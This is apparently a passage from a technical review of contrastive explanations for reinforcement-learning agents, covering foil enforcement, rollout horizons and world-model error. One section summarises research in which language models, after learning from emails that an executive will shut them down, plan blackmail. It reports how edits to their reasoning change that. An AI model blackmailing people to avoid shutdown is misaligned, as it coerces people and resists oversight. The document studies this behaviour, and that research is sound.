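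The printed reward formula needs correction before it is implemented. When the user's action earns a lower immediate reward than the agent's, the difference in brackets is negative, so the formula penalises the action it is meant to favour. The difference is zero when both actions earn the same immediate reward, as at the fork, where every step subtracts 1. Setting λ_f = 0 makes the whole reward zero, although the paper says this setting makes the agent stick to the user's action near the decision. A version that does what the paper intends would replace the bracket with the difference in Q-values, Q_t(s_i, a_t) − Q_t(s_i, a_f), and omit the ratio λ_f / λ when λ_f is 0.

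With that version and λ_f = 0, the robot follows the user's action for as long as w · (1 + ε) is above 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and distance is counted in steps. If σ is 2, the product after one step is 0.78 × 1.1 = 0.86, so the robot turns round and the foil returns 6. If σ is 4, the product is 0.94 × 1.1 = 1.03, so the robot carries on over the ramp and the foil returns 2.3. The value of σ therefore determines which future appears, but the viewer never sees it. With ε at 0.1, the bonus also stops controlling the agent at a distance of about 0.3σ, long before 3σ.

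Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for not forcing the agent to follow the foil. With a λ_f close to 1, the agent can first take a different action, such as stepping round an obstacle before continuing right, if that lets it carry out more of the user's actions later. The simulation also shows how the agent itself would behave, because the agent still selects its actions in its normal way. However, the viewer can't tell how long the agent followed the foil, so a rollout made this way should mark the step at which the agent went back to its own preferences.

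The paper also reports a survey in which 82 people read pairs of written explanations of the agent in the grid and picked the one that better helped them understand its behaviour. Some explanations covered only the next action and others the whole policy. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the policy and gave plenty of information.

This is weak evidence for long foils. The survey measured which explanation people liked, not whether they understood or predicted the agent better. The researchers point out that the best next move in the grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial. Because participants compared example texts, the survey also doesn't show whether the Q_I construction works better than holding an action for a few steps.

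### Foils in ordinary language

*TalkToAgent* lets a user describe the foil in words and handles three kinds of description. Its test system is four connected water tanks, where a learned policy sets the voltages of two pumps every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. In the examples, the program enforces the foil for ten decisions, from second 4,000 to second 4,200, and then returns control to the learned policy.

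A held-action foil fixes the voltages for the whole interval. For example, someone might ask why the agent doesn't set the pumps to 2.5 and 7.5. In the simulation, one lower tank rose above its target and the other fell below its own, and the levels took longer to settle after the agent regained control. Continuing the simulation past the interval is informative here because it shows how hard it is for the agent to correct the levels.

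A behaviour-level foil starts from a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive". A language model turns the word into a number α, and the program adjusts the original actions by the formula

new action = last new action + α × (original action − last new action).

If the agent had raised a voltage from 4 to 6 and kept it there, an α of 0.3 would give 4.6 and then 5.02, while an α of 1.5 would give 7 and then 5.5. A slightly different formula produces "opposite" behaviour. Because these foils are built from the original run's actions, they don't respond to the water levels they cause. A cautious human operator would respond, so these foils may look worse than the behaviour the user had in mind.

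A policy-level foil is a new controller, such as one that sets a pump to 8 when a tank's error is below zero and to 1 otherwise. A language model writes the code for it, so the viewer may see a controller that doesn't match the request. *TalkToAgent* therefore runs the code and passes any error message to a second model, the debugger, which suggests a fix to the first. Once the code runs without errors, a third model, the evaluator, checks whether the resulting actions match the request. The program stops after ten failed attempts.

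The errors the evaluator reported show why the check is needed. In one case, the user wanted the first pump at its maximum whenever a tank was below a certain level, but the generated controller didn't do this consistently. Code like this runs without an error and produces a plausible graph. The researchers tested ten policy requests in seven separate trials and found that the debugger clearly reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures. Without it, the program often repeated the same error. However, the evaluator is also a language model and can miss a mistake. For a simple rule, it would be safer to have an ordinary program check every step of the rollout.

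The headline accuracy figures are for an easier task, which is sorting questions by the type of explanation they call for. On 90 questions the researchers wrote themselves, GPT-4.1 picked the right type 97.5 per cent of the time with a few examples in its prompt and 96.6 per cent without them. It also extracted the details of the question, such as times and voltages, without error. Most of its mistakes involved requests like "keep the same action", which fit more than one type. A language model can therefore sort questions reliably, and current models are better than GPT-4.1, but these figures don't measure whether the explanations were correct or helped anyone. The tests covered only the four tanks, and the program accepts only simple rules as policy-level foils. If a user asks for a comparison with a standard industrial method such as a PID controller, the program returns an error.

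### Re-planning under a constraint

All the designs so far need a foil that specifies what the agent does instead, but people often object to an action without naming an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of automatically generated plans and collected 168 questions. Most commonly, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan included some action at all. In only 35 did they ask why the plan used one action rather than another in a particular state, the kind of question that COViz's design fits. Others were about the order or timing of actions.

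Krarup and colleagues add the foil to the planning problem as a constraint, for instance by forbidding an action or requiring it within a certain time window, and let the planner find a new plan. The user compares the two plans and can then add further constraints. In their running example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets to two shelves, and the original plan takes about 20 time units. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet.

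Suppose the user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet. If the constraint is that Tom loads it at some point, the planner finds a plan that takes longer than the original, at 23.5 units. If Tom has to load it at a particular moment instead of setting up a shelf, the program carries out the original plan up to that moment, has Tom load the pallet and re-plans from there. Both robots are then carrying pallets and no shelf is ready, so the goal can't be reached. Since the two versions of the question get different answers, the builder has to find out which one the user means.

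A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up a third shelf that nobody needed, the planner added that step and left the rest of the plan much the same. This is like the robot that steps towards the ramp and then turns round. They then required the action to contribute to the goal through a chain of later actions. In the new plan, Tom sets up the shelf, puts a pallet on it and picks the pallet up again, which takes 29 units in total and still serves no purpose. They note that ruling out all such detours would probably need a much longer search. It is often easier to ask the user for a constraint closer to what they want, such as "deliver over the ramp" instead of "start towards the ramp".

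Re-planning gives the foil the best chance of a good result, because the planner looks for a good way to complete it. After the ramp repair, a planner with an accurate model that had to start towards the ramp would carry on and get a return of 11.7, whereas the robot's outdated policy turns round and gets 6. But the result shows what a planner could achieve, not what the agent would do. If the agent produces one branch and a planner the other, part of the difference between them comes from the planner's skill. The builder should therefore re-plan from the agent's actual choice as well, so that both branches get the same help. Planners don't always find the best plan, so a bad result for the foil doesn't prove that no good plan exists.

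### When the agent can't handle the foil

If the agent regains control after a long hold, it may be in a situation it never encountered in training and act badly there, which makes the foil look worse than it is. This is the opposite of the error in COViz, where the agent undoes the foil.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how badly a trained agent can do in such situations. One agent controlled a simulated robot for a while, then a second, separately trained agent took over. The takeover points all came from the first agent's best runs, so a good continuation existed. A run counted as a failure if the robot fell over or otherwise ended it early.

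| Robot and training algorithm | Failures in the agent's own runs | Failures after taking over from an agent trained by the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Four-legged "Ant", PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Four-legged "Ant", SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |

PPO and SAC are two widely used training algorithms. The researchers observed that each agent balances by holding its upper body in its own posture, and that an agent that takes over has to correct the posture without falling. This is much easier for an agent with four legs. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the environment, and a builder can't assume that an agent with an excellent record will test the foil fairly.

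*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that is even closer to a contrastive rollout. An agent played the video game Amidar, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then regained control. The researchers also changed the game itself, for example by moving the player's starting position, to create states that no sequence of actions could have reached. The agent did worst in some of these unreachable states, where it often stood still until the game ended. A foil made of actions the agent could have taken can't lead to such states, so the worst failures don't apply to contrastive rollouts. But the agent also overestimated its prospects after the random actions. A foil's Q-value may therefore be too high while its rollout looks too bad, and a viewer who sees both will get contradictory information.

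The repaired ramp shows how this error can hide a mistake. A robot that drives well falls there one time in 50. Suppose that this robot falls one time in ten because it has always taken the corridor and never practised on the ramp. If the program forces it onto the ramp and then returns control, the simulated trip has an expected return of 2.3, instead of the 11.7 for a robot that drives well, and the corridor looks like the right choice. The correct figure is 2.3 for a manager who has to send this robot out today, but 11.7 for an engineer who wants to know whether the robot has learned the best route or whether to retrain it.

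The builder can simulate the alternative twice to tell whether a poor result comes from the alternative itself or from the agent's lack of practice in the states that follow. After the enforced period, the agent's own policy acts in one run, and a controller known to be competent in those states acts in the other. If the results agree, the builder can show either run. If they differ, the viewer should see both, with a note that the agent lacks practice in those states.

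When no second controller exists, the agent's Q-values can help identify rollouts that may be unfair. For humanoid agents trained with SAC, Lan and colleagues found an average Q-value of 590 in the agents' own states. In states taken over from other SAC agents, the average was 305 where the agent coped and 103 where it failed. Individual values varied so much that these two groups overlapped, so a low value is a reason to check the rollout but doesn't prove that it is unfair.

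Developers can also reduce the problem in training. Lan and colleagues restarted agents from states they had visited earlier in training, which cut the failure rate of SAC agents to less than a third in most settings. Witty and colleagues got their best results by starting each training game with 50 random actions. Developers have to use these methods before deployment, however, because both produce a different agent, and explaining a retrained agent does little to explain the old one's decisions.

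It is usually best to enforce the foil just long enough that the agent doesn't return to its original course afterwards. If enforcement ends too soon, the agent can undo the foil. Continuing past that point takes the agent further into unfamiliar states without making the foil clearer.

### Replacing a step in a language model's work

Agents built on language models raise the same two problems. The benchmark in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is the closest equivalent of COViz's design. It tests whether one model can find the mistake that made another model's agent fail a task. A program restores the exact state before a chosen step, carries out a replacement action and lets the same agent continue from there five times.

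Unlike COViz, the program then goes back to the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue from there, also five times. Canale and Soulis call this a paired placebo, and they score a replacement by how much it raises the success rate above the placebo's. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the score is 60 percentage points. Without the placebo it would be 80, because the replacement would get credit for successes that the agent would have had on a second try anyway. An explanation that compares a recorded failure with a fresh rollout of the foil has the same fault.

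A replacement action written by hand may be one the model would never have produced. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training software agents, instead samples the alternative from the agent's own policy after excluding the action the agent took. The sampling favours likely actions but allows some variety.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten and sampled replacements in models that reason in writing before they act. It used fictional scenarios where a model can threaten to expose private information. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might deter it, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came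 from the same model's reasoning in other runs. To produce a fourth type, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning many times from the same point and kept continuations with the intended meaning.

The first three types barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail someone. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion in the blackmail scenario.

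| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect on the nearby reasoning | Model acknowledged it only | Model changed its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other sentences, but they changed their immediate plans only slightly more often. Resampling therefore helps mostly later on, when models tended to overwrite sentences that didn't fit. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models often drift back to their original answer after someone inserts text arguing for another, even when they don't identify the text as foreign. A step can thus look unimportant simply because the model discarded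 its handwritten replacement.

Even a well-chosen replacement may not last, because a model can return to a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever the idea came back, which is equivalent to enforcing the alternative for longer, and counted how many interventions it took to keep the idea out. After a single replacement, all types of sentence in the blackmail reasoning seemed about equally important. Once the researchers kept the deleted idea out for good, sentences that planned the blackmail had a clearly larger effect than the rest, while sentences about self-preservation had almost none.

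Part of the effect of the planning sentences comes from the design of the test, because a model that can't mention a plan to blackmail someone will rarely carry one out. A foil that rules out every way of reaching an outcome will always appear to prevent it. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 100 continuations for each sentence in the main experiments, and the researchers tested it on only a few scenarios. They consider it better suited to studying a decision afterwards than to monitoring a model while it works.

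## Choosing how many steps to simulate

Enforcing the ramp for two steps ensures that the robot crosses it, but the viewer also has to see enough of both trips to compare them. Amitai and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting COViz's horizon. If a rollout has too few steps, the consequences of the foil don't have time to appear, but every extra step gives more influence to events after the decision the viewer asked about. A driving agent that changes lane and crashes a minute later has made many decisions in between, and the crash may have nothing to do with the lane change.

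### How the horizon changes the winner

The table shows the robot's expected total reward after a given number of steps if the program enforces the ramp. The ramp figures are averages over trips with and without a fall.

| Steps simulated | Corridor | Ramp | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| 3 | −3 | −13 | Corridor |
| 6 | −6 | 2.3 | Ramp |
| 12 | 8 | 2.3 | Corridor |

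After three steps, the ramp total includes the penalty for a possible fall but not the reward for a delivery, so the corridor is ahead. The ramp is ahead from step 6 to step 11, because by then the robot has usually delivered if it took the ramp but is still on its way if it took the corridor. The ramp's lead is largest at step 11, at 13.3, and disappears at step 12. COViz's seven-step simulation would end within this range, and the viewer would conclude that the robot had chosen badly.

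A 12-step rollout gives the right answer for the ramp but not for every foil. If the foil is waiting for one step, the robot delivers at step 13, after the rollout ends. The rollout scores waiting at −12 and the corridor at 8, so a one-step delay seems to lose the robot 20 points instead of 1.

### How far ahead the agent looks

For an agent that discounts later rewards, the discount factor γ gives a rough upper limit on the horizon. The weights of all future rewards add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and researchers often treat this sum as the number of steps the agent looks ahead. When γ is close to 1, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond that many steps, so covering nearly all of the weight takes about three times as many.

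| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Share of the weight in the first 7 steps | Steps needed for 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 52% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 30% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 299 |

With γ at 0.99, a seven-step video therefore leaves out rewards that carry 93 per cent of the total discount weight. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the resulting error. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the rewards after the first H steps can change a Q-value by at most γ^H/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the largest possible Q-value is 100, and the limit is 93 after 7 steps, 37 after 100 and 4.9 after 300. A comparison leaves out the end of two branches, so the error in the difference between their Q-values can be twice as large.

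These are worst cases. They describe how far ahead the agent looks, which can be longer than one decision matters. A lane change may make no difference after five steps even though the agent's values cover the next hundred. The delivery robot doesn't discount, so 1/(1 − γ) is infinite and the end of the trip sets the limit instead.

### Rules for ending a rollout

The next table shows the results of several stopping rules for two foils at the fork, the ramp and waiting. Each cell gives the corridor's expected reward followed by the foil's. Over a whole trip, the correct values are 8 and 2.3 for the ramp, and 8 and 7 for waiting.

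| Rule | Foil: ramp trip | Foil: waiting one step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 7 steps | −7 and 2.3 | −7 and −7 |
| Stop after 12 steps | 8 and 2.3 | 8 and −12 |
| Stop both branches when the first one finishes | −5.7 and 2.3 | 8 and −12 |
| Run each branch to its own end | 8 and 2.3 | 8 and 7 |
| Stop when the branches meet again | 8 and 2.3 | 0 and −1 |
| Stop after 7 steps and add the value of the last state | 8 and 2.3 | 8 and 7 |

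A fixed horizon is easy to program and gives the viewer two clips of equal length. It works well where rewards arrive steadily, as on the highway, where the agent earns a reward for its speed and lane at every step. When one large reward comes at the end, a fixed horizon works badly because stopping the simulation one step earlier or later can reverse the result.

Stopping at an event suits tasks with a clear end, such as a delivery or a fall. Both branches have to reach their end, even if one takes much longer. Stopping when the first branch finishes favours the action that gets its result sooner, which at the fork is the ramp. The builder also needs to set a maximum length, because the event may never happen. The builder should choose the event before seeing the rollouts, because otherwise it is too easy to stop just after the foil's first setback.

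The program can stop simulating once both branches reach the same state and the same policy takes over in both, because their prospects are identical from there on. This rule needs the fewest steps when the agent soon undoes the foil. For example, a robot that waits for one step is still where it started and has lost one point, so the viewer needs to see only that step. The branches can arrive at different times, but if the agent discounts rewards, those after the meeting point count for slightly less in the branch that arrives later.

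However, the two branches haven't rejoined if the car is in the same place in both but moving faster in one. In heavy traffic the branches may never match exactly, because other drivers respond to what the agent does, so the builder has to decide how similar they must be to count as rejoined. If the robot falls off the ramp in one branch, that branch never rejoins the corridor trip and has to be simulated to its own end.

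### Adding the value of the last state

When the simulation has to stop early, the agent's state value can stand in for the rest of the trip. The total for a branch of H steps becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H V(s_H),

where s_H is the last simulated state. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, use the same sum to let a robot choose between possible plans, simulating 12 steps of each.

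At the fork, the corridor trip totals 8, with −3 collected in the first three steps and 11 still to come. The ramp trip totals 2.3, with −13 collected in those steps and an average of 15.3 still to come across the robots that have fallen and those that haven't. The totals are the same at every horizon from step 2 onwards. They would be wrong at step 1 because the robot would still turn round then, so the horizon has to be at least as long as the hold.

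The sum for each branch must include the rewards already collected. To rank decisions by importance, COViz compares only the state values at the end of its two branches. Seven steps after the fork, a robot that took the ramp has made its delivery and has nothing left to earn, so its state value is 0, while the robot in the corridor has a state value of 15. An explanation based only on these values would put the corridor 15 points ahead, even though the ramp trip had done better.

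A correct total can still make a poor explanation. After six steps the viewer sees one robot delivering a parcel and another in a corridor with the number 14 beside it. The viewer has to trust that number, which comes from the same agent whose judgement they wanted to check. That judgement can be out of date. After the warehouse repairs the ramp, for instance, the robot's state values are still based on the old risk of falling. Stopping after two steps and adding the state value gives the ramp a total of 2.3, the same as before the repair. Stopping after three gives 11.7, because the simulator has used the new risk. The simulation has to continue past any event that the agent may have misjudged.

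State values are also least reliable in states the agent rarely visits, which is where a foil often leads. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in agents trained inside world models. Short rollouts relied heavily on the value of the last state, which was often far too high. When rollouts ended at a strict uncertainty limit, the trained agents scored close to zero on 16 datasets. Longer rollouts helped because they replaced more of the estimate with simulated rewards. These experiments concerned training, but an explanation that adds the last state's value to the simulated rewards has the same error. The builder should therefore simulate as far as the simulator is reliable and show that value as a separate number.

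### Showing what to expect at each step

A chart of what to expect at each step can show the viewer when one action overtakes the other. Ruggeri's method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, calculates an *expected future outcome* for each step:

O_h(s, a) = E[o_h], where the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

The index h counts the steps after the first, and o_h can be either the reward at step h or an indicator that is 1 if a particular event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. With the indicator, O_h is the probability of the event. The Q-value is the sum of the expected rewards at every step, each multiplied by γ^h.

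For the ramp trip, such a chart would show a 10 per cent chance of a fall at the third step and a 90 per cent chance of a delivery at the sixth. For the corridor, it would show a 100 per cent chance of a delivery at the twelfth. A viewer could see why the ramp is ahead for a while and why the robot still avoids it.

The method learns these expectations from experience without simulating any rollouts. It uses *fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning*, which keeps a separate estimate Q_h of the total outcome over each number of steps h. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the program shifts Q_h(s, a) towards

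o + γQ_{h−1}(s′, a′),

where o is the outcome it has just observed and a′ is an action drawn from the policy for s′. Q₀ is zero. The one-step estimate therefore depends only on observed outcomes, the two-step estimate builds on the one-step estimate, and so on. Subtracting one total from the next isolates a single step: O_h = (Q_{h+1} − Q_h)/γ^h.

Since a′ comes from the policy rather than from the recorded data, the program can learn from an exploring agent, and so estimate the results of actions that the trained agent wouldn't choose. But the definition forces only one action, so to chart the whole ramp trip, the builder would have to take a′ from a policy that crosses the ramp.

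Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must pick up and drop off a passenger before running out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units in the same place, it refueled first and didn't pick up the passenger until about step 18 or later. Two branches that reach the same square with different amounts of fuel have therefore not converged.

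In another situation the policy chose to go south, and the foil was going east. The chart for going south showed a likely pick-up at step 2 and drop-off at step 7, but also about a one-in-two chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first. The difference in expected reward at each step favoured south from step 2 onwards. At step 5 south also seemed safer, because the risk of running out of fuel counted against east, but by step 6 this advantage had disappeared. A chart that ended at step 5 would therefore have given the wrong impression of the risks. By step 29, the last step discussed, the difference in expected reward clearly favoured south, mainly because the route east was longer and included refuelling.

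The researchers also compared the learned probabilities with exact ones. The average errors were tiny for both chosen and rejected actions, and the researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the probability of a drop-off at a given step was off by as much as 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for rejected ones, and the probability of a move by as much as 0.28 and 0.78. The average error is low because most events are very unlikely at most steps, but a viewer who asks about one decision may still get one of the bad estimates.

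An earlier method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, trains the agent itself to predict the numbers for this kind of chart. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single Q-value with a list of N + 1 numbers. The first N are the discounted rewards expected at each of the next N steps, and the last is the sum of the discounted rewards expected after that. The numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value.

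In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The discounted rewards at each step are [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for the coins and [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for the chest, which shows that the drone prefers the coins because it gets most of them before it could reach the chest.

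To learn the list, the program trains the number for i steps ahead towards γ times the next state's number for i − 1 steps ahead. This method learns single-step expectations directly from exploratory data, so a builder doesn't need to learn totals and subtract them. Ruggeri and colleagues use subtraction because, they write, a program can't learn these expectations directly from such data.

Towers and colleagues took agents that other researchers had trained on Atari video games and retrained them to produce the list. In the three games used for tuning, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals, and training was about 10 per cent slower. But the chart describes the retrained agent, so it may not match the original agent's reasons. Temporal Policy Decomposition leaves the agent unchanged and trains separate estimates.

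Their examples used 40 steps, and their agents had a γ of 0.99. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, two-thirds of the Q-value is in the final number, and the chart shows nothing about it. They suggest grouping steps to cover a longer span. For example, six numbers covering five steps each describe the next 30 steps, but with less exact timing.

Their contrastive chart compares firing with doing nothing in the submarine game Seaquest. Firing brings a reward soon, while doing nothing brings a similar reward slightly later, probably because the agent fires at one of the next steps. The difference in reward peaks once in each direction and then stays near zero. If the chart ended between the two peaks, firing would look clearly better, although the choice barely matters over the whole period. The builder can use such a chart to choose a video's length, ending it only after the difference has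 settled.

Neither paper tested the charts on viewers, so we don't know whether they help people understand a decision better than a video does. The charts also show averages, which can hide how much individual trips vary.

### Errors that build up in a world model

A long horizon is only useful if the simulator is still accurate at the end of it. In a world model, an early mistake affects every later prediction. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) works out how fast the error can grow, assuming that the model's error in a single step is at most ε and that one step of the model multiplies any difference between two states by at most L. After k steps, the error is then at most

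ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

If ε is 0.01, the limit after 20 steps is 0.09 for L = 0.9, 0.2 for L = 1 and 1.87 for L = 1.2. Small errors tend to shrink when a car brakes to a halt and grow when a robot balances on two legs. The same model can therefore be suitable for a long rollout in one situation and only a short one in another.

Measurements show the same variety. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four types of world model on simple physical systems. One type was very accurate over short periods, but its error grew exponentially as the rollouts got longer. The error of the other three grew much more slowly, and it fell when they predicted a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured a model's error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves. This fraction rose smoothly from 0.07 after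 5 steps to 0.19 after 75.

Good results over a short period don't guarantee good results over a long one. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained models of a four-legged robot in several ways and compared their errors on normalised measurements.

| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
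| Rollouts of 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Rollouts that lengthen as the model becomes more certain | 0.288 | 0.389 |

Of the three models, the one trained on 8-step rollouts was the best over 32 steps and the worst over 160. A builder therefore has to test a world model over the number of steps the viewer will see.

### Why the foil branch may be less accurate

Tests like these usually replay recorded actions, so they show how accurate the fact branch is likely to be. If the agent rarely takes the foil action, the world model was trained on few examples of what follows it.

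In the worst case, the model's predictions stop depending on the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains how this happens when all the training data come from one policy. If the agent almost always turns left at a junction, a model can predict the next state well by always predicting a left turn, whatever action it receives. A contrastive rollout would then show the same future twice, and the viewer would conclude that the choice made no difference.

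In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) calculate how much accuracy a model can lose on unusual actions. They study a simplified system with linear dynamics, in which the agent adds random variation of size σ to its usual actions. They prove that a model with an average error of δ on these actions can have an error of δ/σ² on a wider range of actions. When σ is 0.1, the second error can be 100 times the first. Not every model has an error this large, but the usual accuracy test can't rule it out. In their experiments, models trained without variation were accurate on the usual actions but inaccurate on alternative ones, and adding more variation to the training data reduced the error on alternative actions.

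The effect also appears in large models that generate video of robots. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. When the robot's actions were unlike the experts', a measure that combines errors in its path with visual failures rose by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres. Training on a wider range of actions lowered the error for all six. According to *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), expert data also cover few states, so a rollout is more likely to reach one the model wasn't trained on.

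These errors can also make the foil look better than it is. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a real robot failing to pick up a piece of fruit, while a world model given the same starting image and actions generates a convincing video of the robot succeeding. An error like this in the foil branch would make the agent's choice look like a mistake.

Two checks can help. One, from Zhou and Zhang, measures whether a model separates actions with different consequences. They simulate pairs of alternatives whose real outcomes are known and calculate how reliably pairs with different outcomes end up further apart in the model than pairs with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five standard types of model scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on two tasks, and a model trained to keep different outcomes apart scored 0.84 and 0.86. The check requires real outcomes,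 so a builder usually has to run it in a hand-built simulator or on recorded experiments.

The second check uses several world models trained on the same data. Where their predictions differ, at least some of them must be wrong. Ni and colleagues trained such a group of models on data from only one of two options, and the predictions differed about ten times as much for the option missing from the data. In their main experiments, they ended a rollout when the difference exceeded its highest level in the training data. In most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts reached at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, so a learned simulator doesn't always restrict an explanation to a few steps. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method that tracks the error accumulated over the whole rollout and stops when it becomes too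 large.

If only the foil branch reaches the limit, the builder can't stop it there and let the other continue, because the totals would cover different periods. Stopping both early may hide the event that decides the comparison, as it does at the fork. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about safety, that what happens after the reliable part of a rollout still affects which action is right. When the deciding event may come after the limit, it is better to tell the viewer that the simulator can't settle the question.

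### When a simulated difference is large enough to trust

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that the error in a comparison is at most the sum of the errors in its two branches. Suppose the model has the rewards right, its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε, and the rewards for a single step span a range R. The error in one branch of H steps is then at most

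½H(H − 1)Rε.

Doubling the horizon from 6 to 12 steps raises the factor ½H(H − 1) from 15 to 66. The delivery robot's reward for a single step ranges from −101 for a fall to 19 for a delivery, so R is 120. If ε is 0.001, the limit is 7.9 for each branch and 15.8 for the comparison, far more than the 5.7-point difference between the corridor and the ramp.

This version of the limit is very cautious because it allows for a fall at every step, even though the robot can fall only once. A tighter version in the same paper uses the actual range of what the robot can still gain or lose, which lowers the limit for the comparison to about 3, less than the corridor's lead. Zhu and colleagues propose acting on a simulated advantage only when it is larger than the possible error, and an explanation should meet the same standard. Builders who can't calculate ε can instead compare simulated and real differences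 for a set of test decisions.

### Setting and reporting the horizon

The following procedure works for both hand-built simulators and world models.

1. Set the hold length first, and make the horizon at least as long.
2. Simulate well beyond the length you expect to show, until both branches have ended or met again. If neither happens, continue for about three times 1/(1 − γ) steps, or as far as the computing budget allows.
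3. Calculate the difference in expected reward after every step, and find the last step at which the leader changes. The horizon has to lie beyond it and beyond the point where the difference settles.
4. With a world model, measure the error at this length separately for usual actions and for foils. If the possible error is larger than the difference, don't name a winner.
5. If the rollouts have to stop earlier, add the value of the last state to both totals and display it separately from the rewards the viewer has seen.
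6. If the full rollout is too long to watch, speed up the uneventful parts instead of cutting the end.

The report to the viewer should give the horizon in steps and in seconds, the rule that ended the rollouts, and any earlier point where the other action was ahead. For the fork, it could read: "Both trips run until the robot delivers or falls, which takes up to 12 steps. On average, the ramp is ahead from step 6 to step 11 because it delivers sooner."

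## Simulating both actions under the same chance events

Even if both branches run to their end, one can look better just by luck. Suppose there is a crowd at the delivery door half the time, and a crowd adds 8 steps to the robot's trip by either route. The corridor trip then takes 12 or 20 steps, and a ramp trip without a fall takes 6 or 14. If the program samples whether there is a crowd separately for each branch, the four possible pairs of trip lengths are equally likely.

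| Corridor trip | Ramp trip without a fall | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, 12 steps | No crowd, 6 steps | Ramp 6 steps faster |
| No crowd, 12 steps | Crowd, 14 steps | Ramp 2 steps slower |
| Crowd, 20 steps | No crowd, 6 steps | Ramp 14 steps faster |
| Crowd, 20 steps | Crowd, 14 steps | Ramp 6 steps faster |

In a quarter of these pairs, the ramp looks slower than the corridor. In paired simulation, the program draws the random outcome once and uses it in both branches, so only the first and last pairs can occur, and the viewer always sees the ramp trip finish 6 steps earlier.

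The corridor has the higher expected return with or without the crowd. The crowd lowers the corridor's expected return from 8 to 4 and the ramp's, including falls, from 2.3 to −1.3.

### On average, or on this occasion

A viewer who asks about the ramp may want to know its average outcome over all the crowds and falls that could happen, or the outcome it would have had this morning, given the chance events that actually occurred.

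The answers can conflict. The corridor is better on average, but the ramp would have been better on nine mornings out of ten. The average is the fair standard for judging the robot's decision, because the robot can't know in advance whether it will fall. A manager who instead compares the routes morning by morning will conclude that the robot usually chooses wrongly.

An incident investigation concerns a single occasion. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault means showing that the injury wouldn't have happened without the doctor's mistake. The paper proposes simulating what a learned treatment policy would have done for past patients, so that doctors can review the cases where the outcome would have changed most.

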